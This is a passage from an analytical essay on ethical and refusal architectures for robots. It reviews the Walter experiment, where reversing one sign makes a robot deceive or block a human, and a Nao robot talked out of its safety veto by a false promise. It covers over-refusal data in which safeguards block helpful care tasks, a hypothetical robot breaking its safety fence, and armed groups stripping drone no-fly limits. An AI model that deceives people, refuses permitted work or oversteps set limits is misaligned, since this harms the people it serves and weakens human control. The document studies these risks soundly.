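1. **Generation.** It listed five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button.
2. **Prediction.** It compared the human's direction of movement with the direction of each button and assumed that she was heading for the closer match. It then extended both robots' paths. If they would come within 0.5 m of each other, it assumed that collision avoidance would stop them there. If Walter pointed to a button, it assumed that the human would go to it.
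3. **Evaluation.** It scored where each robot would end up.

The score for robot $j$ after action $n$ is

$$q_{n,j} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-10\,(d_{n,j}-0.25)\right)}$$

where $d_{n,j}$ is the robot's predicted final distance, in metres, from the wrong button. The score rises from near 0 to near 1 as the distance grows, passing 0.5 at 25 cm. The architecture paper, which used the same two constants, says that its authors chose them arbitrarily and that other values gave similar results. If the buttons are 1.5 m apart, a robot on the correct button scores about 1.00 and a robot on the wrong one about 0.08.

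The line that Vanderelst and Winfield changed determines whose score counts. The helpful Walter uses the human's score ($q_n = q_{n,h}$), the competitive one uses the robot's own ($q_n = q_{n,e}$), and the aggressive one uses the negative of the human's score ($q_n = -q_{n,h}$). The layer imposes the action with the highest total if the best and worst totals differ by more than 0.2.

Suppose the human is walking towards the wrong button, and Walter stands halfway between the buttons and can reach either before her. The formula then gives these totals:

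| Walter's action | Where the human ends up | Helpful | Competitive | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | On the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.99 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | On the wrong button | 0.08 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the wrong button | 50 cm from the wrong button | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point to the correct button | On the correct button | 1.00 | 0.99 | −1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | On the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.99 | −0.08 |

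The helpful Walter points to the correct button, while the competitive Walter walks to it himself and leaves the human to lose. For the aggressive Walter, the published formula ranks three actions equally. In the experiment he did nothing, so something other than the formula must have broken the tie.

If the human starts towards the correct button instead, the helpful Walter leaves her alone. The competitive Walter walks to the same button and blocks her way. The aggressive Walter points to the wrong button, since no other action will send her there. She changes course and loses.

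The competitive Walter is less competitive than it appears, because the formula rewards distance from the wrong button rather than pressing the correct one. It already scores 0.99 by standing still, and on these assumptions it walks to the correct button for a gain of less than 0.01.

The plots show three replications per condition, or 18 runs across three versions of Walter and two starting choices for the human. The "human" was also a robot programmed to follow Walter's pointing, so the aggressive Walter's deception could hardly fail. A real player who had lost twice on Walter's advice would probably stop taking it. The experiment shows that the changed program behaved as programmed, a result Vanderelst and Winfield call "hardly surprising".

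### How the authors changed their minds

At first they drew a milder conclusion. In *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, a blog post about the experiment, Winfield (2016) thought people should build ethical robots despite the risk of hacking, because "the benefits far outweigh the risks" and because there might be no choice with driverless cars. To prevent hacking, he suggested that a robot should have to get a cryptographic ticket from a secure server before switching on its ethics. In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) also advocated ethical robots and called for laws to stop people from misusing them.

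The published paper of 2018 reports the same experiment, with the same formula and the same three replications. The authors had changed the argument around it. They now described three risks in detail:

- A manufacturer might build in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit customers. They compare this to Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal.
- A user or support engineer might choose bad ethical settings, by accident or on purpose. Their remedy is to have no adjustable settings.
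- A hacker might alter the rules. They consider this the most serious risk, and imagine someone turning a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons.

In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure. People can reasonably change their minds by thinking harder about the same evidence, but the experiment alone doesn't explain the doubts, because the researchers had already seen its results when they recommended building ethical robots.

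The 2018 paper also differs from the preprint on what should happen when a robot fails to authenticate its rules. In the preprint, the failure disables the robot, whereas in the 2018 paper it disables only the ethical rules and the robot keeps running. The later design makes sense if a robot with no ethical rules is safer than one with corrupted rules. However, it also means that an attacker who can block the connection can switch off the ethical rules without stealing a key.

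In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Winfield describes work on ethical machines as a scientific attempt to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour, but he remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world. He and Vanderelst did not keep their design secret. Their paper prints all three versions of the critical line, and in the preprint they promised to share the code and data, though it had only a placeholder where the web address should have been.

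### The comparison nobody made

The helpful, competitive and aggressive Walters all have the same architecture, including the ethical layer. The experiment compares three ways of using a score, so it can't show that adding the layer makes a robot more dangerous. Testing that would require a robot without the layer, playing the same game against the same swindler.

An obedient Walter with the same X-ray vision but no ethical layer would mislead the player if the swindler passed himself off as the operator and told it to "point to the other cup". A Walter whose ethical layer put the player's interests above orders, as the 2016 robot put human safety above them, would predict her loss and refuse. The layer therefore protects her from someone who can give orders but can't change the program. Someone who can change the program could make either robot harm her, by reversing a sign in the ethical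 layer or inserting a harmful order in the obedient robot.

Vanderelst and Winfield's best argument is that an ethical layer saves an attacker work. To make an ordinary robot look for ways to hurt people, the attacker would have to write software that finds people, predicts what they will do and works out what would harm them. A good ethical layer already does all of this, so he only has to add a minus sign. The robot can then keep finding new ways to do harm without further orders, and the same change might work on every robot of that model.

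But other robots can use prediction too. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) lists uses for the same kind of internal simulation that have nothing to do with protecting people, such as keeping the robot itself safe and imitating another robot's goals, and proposes using it to let robots tell each other stories. A robot that plans routes around people may score a route lower the closer it passes to someone, and reversing that score would send the robot towards them. Chess programs and delivery planners can be reversed in the same way, because they also rank predicted outcomes. Leaving out the ethical layer makes the reversal less convenient, but a robot that has to move safely among people still needs much of the same software for predicting and scoring outcomes.

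Whether the ethical layer makes hacking easier is also an open question. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that concentrating a robot's ethics in a few rules makes it "uniquely vulnerable to cyber-attack", but they changed their own code and did not ask anyone to break in. A proper test would give several teams of attackers the same access and the same time on two robots that differed only in the ethical layer, then record how often each team caused harm and how severe the harm was. It should include attackers who can only speak to the robot, because they are probably far more common than people who can rewrite its software.

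A small set of rules is also easier to defend. Engineers can encrypt it, compare it with a signed copy and test it separately. If someone only inserted a minus sign, the change would show up the first time anyone played the shell game with Walter. A small bias that appeared only outside the test laboratory would be much harder to find. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that encryption and authentication are feasible, but doubt that they would stop a determined hacker who was prepared to steal the keys. They are right, but the software that controls a car's brakes has the same weakness.

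Readers commenting on Winfield's 2016 blog post suggested other repairs. One proposed a separate processor, wired directly to the motors, that would stop the robot whenever it predicted harm to a human, with similar checks elsewhere in the system. Another proposed combining the ethical score with a measure of how effective an action is, so that inverting the result would produce a robot that was bad at doing harm. A hacker who understood this could invert only the ethical score, but would have to find it first. The second reader also objected that one design's failure doesn't show that every design will fail. These proposals were untested, but Vanderelst and Winfield didn't test a repair either.

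Removing adjustable settings would have a drawback too, because users and support engineers could no longer correct a bad rule, such as the scoring that sent the 2016 robot to the person who needed help least. Researchers have continued to work on adjustable ethics, for example in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024).

The result is hardest to apply to robots that language models control. Claude Fable 5.1, the model that refused to stab a doll in all 20 trials, learned to refuse through training, so its refusals do not depend on one readable line of code that a hacker could reverse. This makes them harder to check. Ben Byford, one of Winfield's co-authors in 2019, points out that people may be unable to find out what an ethical machine built with machine learning is trying to do, whatever its designers intended. The refusals are not necessarily harder to remove,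 and the Nao experiment gives no evidence either way.

### The wider dispute over explicit ethics

The most direct published reply is *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018), which distinguishes two meanings of "ethical robot". An ethically aligned machine behaves acceptably by whatever means, while a machine with ethical reasoning solves moral problems for itself. A cash machine that doesn't cheat its customers is aligned but does no ethical reasoning.

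Cave and colleagues take Vanderelst and Winfield's warning seriously. If a machine's ethical reasoning is easy to corrupt, they see that as a serious argument against building it. But they also point out that machines without ethical reasoning can be corrupted, so leaving it out does not solve the problem, and that adding it might make some systems more resilient. They also warn of a danger the Nao experiment did not test, which is that a corrupted machine that can explain itself might persuade people that its harmful actions were right. The explanation module that Vanderelst and Winfield proposed but did not build would be an obvious way for this to happen.

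They also offer a way to judge when a robot needs ethical reasoning. Suppose a factory has to shut down its machines whenever a person walks in. Detecting the person may be difficult, but the moral rule is simple, and a designer can write it in advance. Reasoning becomes useful when duties conflict in more ways than a designer can list, as when a care robot has to weigh a patient's health against her right to refuse medicine. By this standard, Walter barely reasons about ethics. Walter's designers decided what was good for the player and gave the robot a formula for it, so the experiment is weak evidence about machines that have to work out how to balance two duties.

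Other critics object to ethical machines for reasons unrelated to hacking. In 2018, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins published a critique of researchers' reasons for building them. According to Poulsen and colleagues, the pair examined six: that such machines are inevitable, and that they would prevent harm, earn public trust, prevent immoral use, reason better than people, and help people understand morality. They argued that a machine built to avoid harm should be called safe rather than moral, and that commercial development should stop. Winfield replied that a halt was premature because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed.

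Several of his co-authors doubted that safety is enough. Fabio Fossa imagines a weak but clear-headed patient who decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her without injuring her, so it is safe, but many people would consider this wrong. He sees three options for driverless cars: ban them, build them without moral rules, or build them with some. He prefers the third.

Adam Poulsen would keep ethical reasoning but put safety above it. In his example, a patient can steer an autonomous wheelchair as she likes until she is about to hit something, when the wheelchair takes over. This would limit some of the damage in Vanderelst and Winfield's scenario. If a hacker reversed the wheelchair's ethical rules but not its collision avoidance, the wheelchair might ignore what the patient wanted, but it still shouldn't run anyone over.

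Fixed safety rules can do harm as well. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a drunk woman trying to escape domestic violence in a car with a breathalyser. A car that never starts for a drunk driver leaves her in danger, while one that weighs the consequences might let her drive, and she could then kill two other people. They use the case to argue against ethical machines, since it is unclear how anyone should program them. Poulsen agrees that a breathalyser should not make ethical decisions. But the simple rule also leaves the woman in danger, so the case supports obedient or rule-bound machines less clearly than it first seems to.

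Amanda Sharkey, who writes on robot ethics, is more cautious. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017), she calls for a clear position on whether anyone can develop a robot that deserves to be called good. According to *Do We Need Ethical AI?*, a post about her work on the blog Conscious Entities, she thinks researchers can either keep trying to make robots fit for moral decisions or keep robots away from such decisions, and she prefers the second. Her reasons are that robots don't understand the background to human situations and are not moral agents. Both problems would remain even if engineers made robots impossible to hack.

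The post replies that the research should continue because it may teach people something about ethics, even if nobody uses the robots to make decisions. It also expresses doubt that driverless cars will often need ethics, because a driver who tries not to crash, and tries to reduce the impact if a crash is unavoidable, will handle nearly every real case. *Machine Ethics*, an editorial for a journal's special issue on the subject, argues instead that cars and medical systems will inevitably make choices with ethical consequences and therefore need ethical values.

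Erica Neely, another of Poulsen's co-authors, thinks the answer depends on the robot's job. She considers preventing misuse a poor reason to build ethical machines, since almost any object can be misused and nobody insists that all objects be light in case someone drops one on a passer-by. She gives the example of an elderly woman who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the robot is there to extend its owner's reach, like a grabber for high shelves, it should bring the wine without judging her. If the woman has agreed to let it look after her health, it should probably refuse. In palliative care, where her comfort matters most, it should probably bring the wine.

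## Experiments with robots that refuse orders

Neely's wine-serving robot would need a way to decide whether to carry out each order. Briggs and Scheutz (2015) describe an early mechanism for this in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*. Engineers had already built robots that refused an order because they had no procedure for it or could not physically do it. Briggs and Scheutz added reasons for refusing based on who was giving the order and what might happen if the robot obeyed.

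### Five checks on an order

The mechanism rests on what linguists call felicity conditions, the circumstances in which it makes sense to accept a request. Briggs and Scheutz list five:

1. Knowledge: does the robot have a procedure for the action?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to perform the action?
3. Priority and timing: can it do so right now?
4. Social role: does the speaker have the authority to oblige it?
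5. Permissibility: would the action break a rule?

The last two conditions have logical rules behind them. Let $\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi)$ mean that robot $\alpha$ has a duty to do $\varphi$, and let $\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi)$ mean that it may leave $\varphi$ undone. The robot takes on a goal under this rule:

$$\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

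The robot carries out an order only if it has a duty to act and no permission to decline. The duty depends on the speaker's role. A supervisor can impose ordinary goals, but only an administrator can impose certain reserved ones. The robot may decline any order that might harm someone, including itself, so the speaker's rank alone cannot make it carry out an unsafe order.

The program processes each sentence the robot hears in four steps. It determines whether the sentence is an order, looks for a procedure that would carry it out, applies the rule above, and checks whether the attempt has failed. The excuse the robot gives depends on the step at which the order fails.

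In the demonstration, a Nao humanoid on a table sits down and stands up when told to. Then the experimenter tells it to walk forward, towards the edge. It replies that it can't, because there is "no support ahead". He repeats the order, and it objects that walking is unsafe. He promises to catch it and gives the order again, and it walks off the edge.

The two refusals come from different steps. When the robot first hears the order, nothing in its memory marks the walk as dangerous, so the program accepts the goal and starts the walking routine. The routine fails when a sonar reading shows no surface ahead, and the program stores the lack of support as a fact. When the experimenter repeats the order, that fact makes the walk unsafe under the rule, so the program rejects the goal before the routine starts. The promise to catch the robot then counts as an exception to the rule.

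The experimenter can therefore lift the robot's veto with one sentence, even a false one. Writing in Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz admit that a malicious person could have tricked their "credulous" robot into a damaging fall. The safety rule also covers only the hazards someone has written down. It counts harm to anyone, so in principle it protects the neighbour from the hot soup, but only if a programmer has thought of soup, windows and people below. The rule applies whenever harm is possible, however unlikely, so a robot with a complete list of hazards might refuse to carry a kettle. Briggs and Scheutz present all this as proof of concept and report no error rates.

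An article in Scientific American describes an experiment on how people respond when a robot objects. Volunteers had to order a Nao robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it had just "built". When the robot obeyed at once, every volunteer had it destroy that tower. When it protested, finally kneeling and making a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 left the tower standing. The robot's objection had no merit, since nobody needed the tower. A robot that wrongly refuses an order may therefore get its way about half the time, at least when little is at stake.

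### Looking beyond the next order

A robot that checks one order at a time can miss a danger further along. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives the example of a guide robot whose blind handler asks for a left turn. The turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing that the handler cannot safely navigate. Mirsky argues that the robot should speak up at the turn, when another route is still easy to take.

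This requires five steps, which Mirsky worked out earlier with Peter Stone. The robot keeps a standing objective (keep the handler safe) and interprets the immediate one (turn left). It infers the handler's whole plan from the order and the surroundings, then checks the plan against both objectives. If they conflict, it mediates by suggesting another route, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the order. An early suggestion disrupts the handler much less than a refusal at the kerb, because she still reaches her destination. However, a robot that guesses the plan wrongly will object to safe turns.

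Mirsky also describes what disobedience would look like at six levels of autonomy, from a factory arm that repeats fixed motions (level 0) to a system that sets its own strategy (level 5). At level 2, a robot vacuum refuses to keep cleaning because a small animal is in its path. At level 3, a surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding. At level 4, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire.

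Two different kinds of disobedience are placed on a single scale here. The vacuum stops, which usually leaves things as they were. The warehouse robot breaks a limit that people set for safety, and if it has mistaken steam for smoke, it is driving explosives among people for no reason. Critics of autonomous architectures worry mostly about the second kind, and a designer can allow the first without it. Even Mirsky's mildest example has this problem. In it, a grammar checker "corrects" a legal document after the user has rejected the correction, though the user may well have been right.

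Mirsky argues that research should begin where the robot and the person share the same objectives, as with guide robots, and leave law enforcement for later. Mirsky also says designers should set the boundaries of the robot's autonomy and keep ultimate control, and warns that people could exploit a capacity to disobey and turn it against the robot's own safeguards, which would then need a second layer of protection. Starting with shared objectives is sensible, but it leaves malicious operators out of the early research.

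The guide-dog game of Hornig and Mirsky also assumes that the follower always recognises a harmful action and that the surroundings don't change. Under the game's scoring, the follower gains nothing from reaching the goal, so its best outcome is to be stuck in a safety trap with a handler who keeps proposing harmful actions. A handler can prevent this by insisting on actions that reach the goal, if any exist. Hornig and Mirsky also note that real systems make mistakes. This makes such a trap especially dangerous, because each new harmful order is another chance for the follower to obey by accident.

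### A governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor applies much the same logic as the Nao's to weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a component bolted on between a robot's control system and its actuators. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. When the control system proposes to fire, the governor converts sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as that the target is close to a medical facility. It then asks four questions:

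1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Is the action free of every active prohibition? These come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement.
3. Does at least one obligation in the rules of engagement require force?
4. Can some choice of weapon and firing position keep the expected damage to civilians in proportion to the target's military importance?

If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot and reports the reason to the human commander. The robot also needs an obligation to fire, so it doesn't fire if it has no instructions. An article in Communications of the ACM describes this obligation as "human-generated", which means that people still decide what the robot is for.

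Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it has permission to attack. The researchers had set its control system to attack every identified enemy, so the system proposes to fire. The governor classes the cemetery as a protected cultural site, blocks the attack, and sends the commander the reason.

The simulation showed that the governor applied its rules correctly when given correct facts. It did not test whether a drone could tell soldiers from mourners, or a cemetery from a park. Even a governor with perfect logic will approve an attack on a wedding if the sensors misidentify it as a convoy. Arkin and colleagues assume accurate identification of targets, which they call "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". The simulation also did not compare the robot with human soldiers, although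 the project's hypothesis is that robots could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers do.

A second module, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot after something has gone wrong. It keeps a running total that the designers call guilt, while making clear that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it caused with its own forecast. A bad result $j$ adds roughly

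$$\text{Guilt}_{ij} = a_j(\beta_j - \theta_i)$$

where $\beta_j$ is a weighted count of the casualties and damage, $\theta_i$ is a threshold for robot $i$, and $a_j$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for more important missions. As the total rises, the adaptor disables the robot's most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. The total cannot fall during the mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

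In the test scenario, a drone forecasts no civilian harm from a bomb that then kills two civilians, and its total goes up. Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily and stress that the values are placeholders. But the structure would be flawed even with better numbers, because $a_j$ shrinks as the mission's importance grows, so the same deaths count for less when a commander rates the mission highly. Both modules can restrain a careless robot, but they depend heavily on the honesty of the people who write the rules and rate the targets.

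### Measuring refusals

The Nao and drone experiments don't show how often a robot that can refuse orders decides wrongly. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduces a simulator to measure this. Each order is a number between 0 and 1 that represents its risk, with no simulated robot body or physical setting. The agent (the program being tested) receives a noisy version of that number. It can obey, refuse in any of four styles, propose an alternative, or ask for clarification, which halves the noise. The simulated users differ in traits such as impatience and tolerance for risk, and formulas update their trust and mood.

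The simplest agent always obeys. Another refuses when the estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold. Kuzmenko and Shvai trained a third by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. The score gave the most weight to avoiding harm, then to progress on the task, and included small terms for refusing, explaining and keeping the user's trust at a moderate level.

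| Agent | Unsafe rate | Refusals per episode | Justified refusals | Unjustified refusals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 70.2% | 0 | – | 0 |
| Refuses above a fixed risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% | about 1 |
| Trained agent | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% | about 4 |

The last column is derived from the two before it. An episode is one simulated session with one user. Two other rule-based agents, which also took into account the user's mood or human ratings, had unsafe rates of about 25%.

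The "unsafe" rate is the share of risky orders that the agent obeyed and that then led to harm, so risky orders obeyed without harm don't count. For the agent that always obeys, the rate is therefore how often the simulator turns an obeyed risky order into harm. Kuzmenko and Shvai set that frequency, so the 70.2% reflects their setting rather than a finding about obedient robots. The comparison between agents is more informative. If obeyed risky orders led to harm equally often for each agent, the agent with the fixed threshold obeyed about 37% of risky orders, and the trained agent obeyed fewer than 1%.

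A refusal is "justified" if the order's true risk was above the agent's threshold at that moment. The threshold changes with the user's trust and mood, so the same refusal can be justified with one user and unjustified with another. Kuzmenko and Shvai intend low trust to make refusal more likely, but their formula raises the threshold when trust is low. An agent that refuses above the threshold would then refuse less often.

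The trained agent's figures also vary. In a comparison averaged over five training runs, the same basic method had an unsafe rate of 1.7% with 14.2 refusals per episode. With unfamiliar users and added disturbances, the comparison's four trained agents had unsafe rates of 8.3% to 11.4%, with 25 to 31 refusals. The best of them was prevented from obeying when the risk looked high. Its unsafe rate was still 1.3% in ordinary conditions and 8.3% in the harder ones, although Kuzmenko and Shvai write that this restriction "eliminates unsafe compliance".

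The most useful result may come from removing the options to ask and to propose an alternative. When the agent could only say yes or no to an order, the unsafe rate rose from 1.7% to 5.0% and the number of refusals fell slightly.

Kuzmenko and Shvai studied how people feel about refusals by showing ten short written scenes to 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine. In one scene, a supervisor asked a robot to carry a crate over its weight limit. The robot either complied, refused and expressed concern, or refused and offered to fetch a dolly. On a seven-point scale, readers rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 when it complied, 6.11 when it expressed concern, and 6.20 when it offered to fetch a dolly.

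All ten scenes involved a clearly risky request, so refusing was always right. The study therefore shows that people approve of sensible refusals they read about, but it did not test unnecessary ones. The simulator has the same gap because its trust formula is based on these ratings. Trust rises after a safe outcome or an explained refusal and falls after harm, but no term lowers it when the robot refuses a harmless order. This helps explain how the trained agent could refuse 19 times per episode and still score 0.98 out of 1 for trust.

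Even so, the benchmark is close to the comparison needed to judge an architecture, because it changes the control system while keeping the orders and users the same. Obedient control caused the most harm, and adding a single threshold prevented nearly two-thirds of it. If this result held on real robots, it would be a reason to publish the threshold rather than withhold obedient designs.

### When the robot has to touch people

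A care robot often has to use force that would be violent in another context. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) tested whether a safeguard against harmful force also blocks helpful force. They gave three vision-language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini) a picture and a task, and asked what forces a robot should apply. The safeguard was a short instruction, based on Asimov's first law, that told the model to stop if its answer might injure someone.

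In one case study, Xie and colleagues asked for wrenches, an engineering term for a combined push and twist. They paired three helpful tasks (setting a dislocated wrist, making a surgical incision and massaging a neck) with three violent ones involving the same parts of the body. Over 1,800 queries, the safeguard cut harmful responses from 53% to 19% and helpful ones from 50% to 38%. Helpful responses fell from 49% to 30% for the incision and from 67% to 53% for the wrist, but stayed at 33% for the neck massage, the most ordinary of the three tasks. It matters little if a home robot won't perform surgery.

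The other case study asked how hard a robot should grip a wrist or neck, and included gentle tasks such as checking a swollen wrist for a fracture. Here harmful responses fell from 67% to 1.7%, which is one response in 60, but helpful ones fell from 91% to 45%. The averages hide three very different results:

| Model | Harmful grips without safeguard | Helpful grips without safeguard | Helpful grips with safeguard |
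|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 99% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 73% | 0% |

The safeguard eliminated nearly all of GPT-4.1 Mini's harmful grips and kept every helpful one. Claude already refused all the harmful grips without it, so the safeguard prevented no harm and eliminated all the helpful grips. Only Gemini showed a trade-off between preventing harmful grips and keeping helpful ones, so the trade-off isn't universal.

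These percentages are based on numbers in the models' replies. A wrench counted as helpful or harmful if its size was above 5, with no unit specified, and a grip counted if its value was above zero. No robot moved, and nobody checked whether the "helpful" force would have set the wrist or broken it. In some replies, Claude planned to break the robot's wrist instead of the person's. All three models are well over a year old. In a preliminary check, OpenAI's o3 and o4 reasoning models refused every task, harmful or helpful.

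Xie and colleagues want safeguards that prevent harm without getting in the way, and they think robots will have to learn the boundary partly through experience, including mistakes. Their strongest example is night-time care for elderly people, where much of the work involves adjusting someone's limbs and there are too few human carers. It also shows the difficulty of learning from mistakes, because the robot would make them on a frail person who is alone with it.

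### The newest tests of instruction-following robots

Recent benchmarks mostly find the opposite fault, that models refuse too little. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) pairs 1,250 images from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should either decline or ask to clarify. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so for 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model made for planning robot actions, for only 16.5%. Researchers have also shown that people can get instruction-following robots to carry out harmful orders.

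A robot that refused everything would score 100% on those 6,069 instructions, so researchers also need to measure usefulness. *HazardArena* (2026) points out that a clumsy robot can look safer than a skilled one because it fails at the hazardous task. HazardArena therefore pairs each unsafe scene with a safe one that has the same layout and involves the same movements. A robot that succeeds in the safe scene and holds back in the unsafe one has told the two apart, whereas a clumsy robot or one that refuses everything would fail in the safe scene. *SayDo* (2026) also uses matched controls, with ordinary instructions that don't mention the hazard.

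When a robot should not simply obey an order, refusing is often the wrong response. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) asks a model to choose whether to continue, adapt its behaviour or seek human help, and assesses its explanation of the risk and its next action. The model gets full credit only if its choice, reasons and action are all appropriate. A robot that stops for a bad reason would therefore lose credit, although it would score well on a simple count of refusals.

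Some current refusals seem to happen for the wrong reasons. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* also tested seven models in simulation, where refusals fell about as sharply as on the physical arm. In the transcripts, models missed the hazard, named it without working out the consequences, or recognised it and acted anyway. When they did refuse, it was often because they were unsure what an object was, not because the action was harmful. If uncertainty is what prompts these refusals, better cameras could make the robots less safe by removing it.

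### What a refusal costs

The benefit of a safeguard depends on how often people give harmful orders, which none of these experiments can measure. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the orders to a gripping robot are harmful, that carrying one out does harm $h$, and that a helpful grip is worth $v$. On the averages from Xie and colleagues' grip study, the safeguard prevents about 65 in every 100 harmful grips and blocks 46 in every 100 helpful ones. It does more good than harm if

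$$0.65\,q\,h \;>\; 0.46\,(1-q)\,v$$

If one order in 1,000 is harmful, the safeguard is worth having only when the harm $h$ is about 700 times the benefit $v$ or more. That is easily true when the harm is a death and the benefit is a neck massage, but probably not when the harm is a bruise and the benefit is finding a fracture. The safeguard is worth having for GPT-4.1 Mini at any positive $q$, because it did not reduce the help the model gave. It prevented no harm with Claude, so it is never worth having for that model.

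The value $v$ also depends on who else is there. If a robot refuses to lift a patient's arm, a nurse can lift it herself and lose only a minute, but an elderly person alone at night may get no help at all. Written scenes and simulated users don't capture this difference, or show how people respond to repeated unnecessary refusals. They might rephrase the order, give up, or look for a way to turn the safeguard off.

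That last possibility matters most for the malicious operator. Xie and colleagues' safeguard is a paragraph of text, and the fixed threshold in Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulator is a single number. An owner who controls the software could delete the paragraph or raise the threshold, and neither team tested that. Their results apply to someone who can give the robot orders but cannot change its program, such as a visitor, a patient or a careless user.

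## How published robot software has been used, and what limits exist

Anyone who downloads open-source robot software can rewrite it and remove its safeguards. Armies and armed groups have used such software for years, so there is some evidence of how people use published control systems. Righetti and Boulanin name three robotics projects that have found military uses: the Robot Operating System, the flight software Betaflight, and a ground-control program that they call QGround. They describe each in about a sentence and do not say whether users steered their machines or left decisions to the software, though it may be possible to infer this from what each program does.

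### What armies and armed groups reused

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a set of tools and a common format that let the separate programs in a robot exchange data. One program might send out camera images, another might report the obstacles in them, and a third might turn commands from a planner or a person with a joystick into wheel speeds. Its developers had civilian robots in mind, but a military branch of the software, ROS-M, now supports work on autonomous military systems. This reuse was aimed at autonomy, although ROS mainly provides the connections between programs, which a remote-controlled vehicle also needs.

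If the developers of ROS had not released it, armies would probably have lost only some time and money, because a defence ministry can pay engineers to write another way of passing data between programs. Many university laboratories don't have the money to do that. In a shorter version of their argument for IEEE Spectrum, the same two authors write that losing access to resources like ROS would be devastating for robotics.

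Betaflight controls small drones with several rotors, and Ukrainian manufacturers use it widely in drones that fly into a target and explode. It compares the drone's actual rotation with the rotation the pilot commands with the sticks, and corrects the motor speeds many times a second. It does not choose where the drone goes, so the manufacturers reused an obedient control system. They would have to add another program to make a drone recognise a tank and follow it without a pilot.

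Withholding Betaflight might have slowed the manufacturers down, but textbooks have covered this kind of control for decades. Righetti and Boulanin also think people in Ukraine could modify so many drones mainly because commercial drones had become cheap. Open software and 3D printing made the work easier. It is also unclear whether preventing this use would have been desirable. They point out that military use is not necessarily misuse, and that open technology has arguably helped Ukrainians defend their country.

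For almost a decade, armed groups such as the Islamic State have used commercial drones and open-source software like QGround to carry out attacks in the Middle East and get around no-fly zones. "QGround" is probably QGroundControl, a program people use to plan a drone's route on a map, send it to the drone and monitor the flight. The drone flies the route by itself, so it has some autonomy in how it carries out the task, but a person chooses every point along the way.

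The no-fly zones are probably the limits that manufacturers program into commercial drones to keep them away from places such as airports. If so, the armed groups wanted more obedient drones than the ones on sale, and used open software to remove limits that could override the operator's orders.

Withholding the software would have had its best chance of working in this case, because an armed group usually has fewer engineers than a defence ministry. But the developers would have had to foresee the danger before release, because once copies circulate, taking down the original mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules.

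In two of the three cases, people reused software that carries out human orders, and in the ROS case they reused parts that suit either kind of control. None of the three cases shows a published autonomous architecture choosing its own targets. Righetti and Boulanin warn that open work could give existing weapons vision-based navigation, autonomous targeting or the ability to swarm, but they list these as possibilities. Three examples chosen to illustrate a danger can't show how common each kind of reuse is. Righetti and Boulanin recommend systematically recording which technology people misuse, where and for what, and suggest that a committee of the engineering society IEEE do it. Such a record would be more useful for judging architectures than another list of scenarios.

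Future cases may be different. According to the same paper, the US and Chinese militaries reportedly both use Llama, a language model whose weights Meta published, and robot models are becoming general enough to work with many bodies and sensors. Misusing such a model takes less engineering than misusing a set of parts. Someone who misused π0.5, whose weights are public, would again be reusing software that obeys its operator, but π0.5 has far more skills than Betaflight.

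Attackers can also use open-source code to get into other people's robots. In 2024 two software foundations warned that unknown people had tried to insert a backdoor into XZ Utils, a package that comes with Linux. A similar change to a widely used robotics package could reach many robots at once, whatever their architecture. Most ROS users admit that they don't invest enough in security. Righetti and Boulanin treat this as a failure to secure the code rather than as a dual-use problem, which seems right. The remedy is better maintenance, and fewer people could help with that if the code were secret.

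### Scoring the risk of a release

To decide what to release, Righetti and Boulanin recommend a standard method from risk management. A researcher lists what could go wrong, then rates how likely it is and how bad it would be. Likelihood depends on how mature the work is, how the researcher releases it, and how much skill someone would need to misuse it. Severity depends on who or what would suffer, how directly the misuse would cause the harm, and whether it would happen once in one place or repeatedly on a large scale. Each rating runs from 1 to 3, and their product is the risk:

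| Likelihood | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
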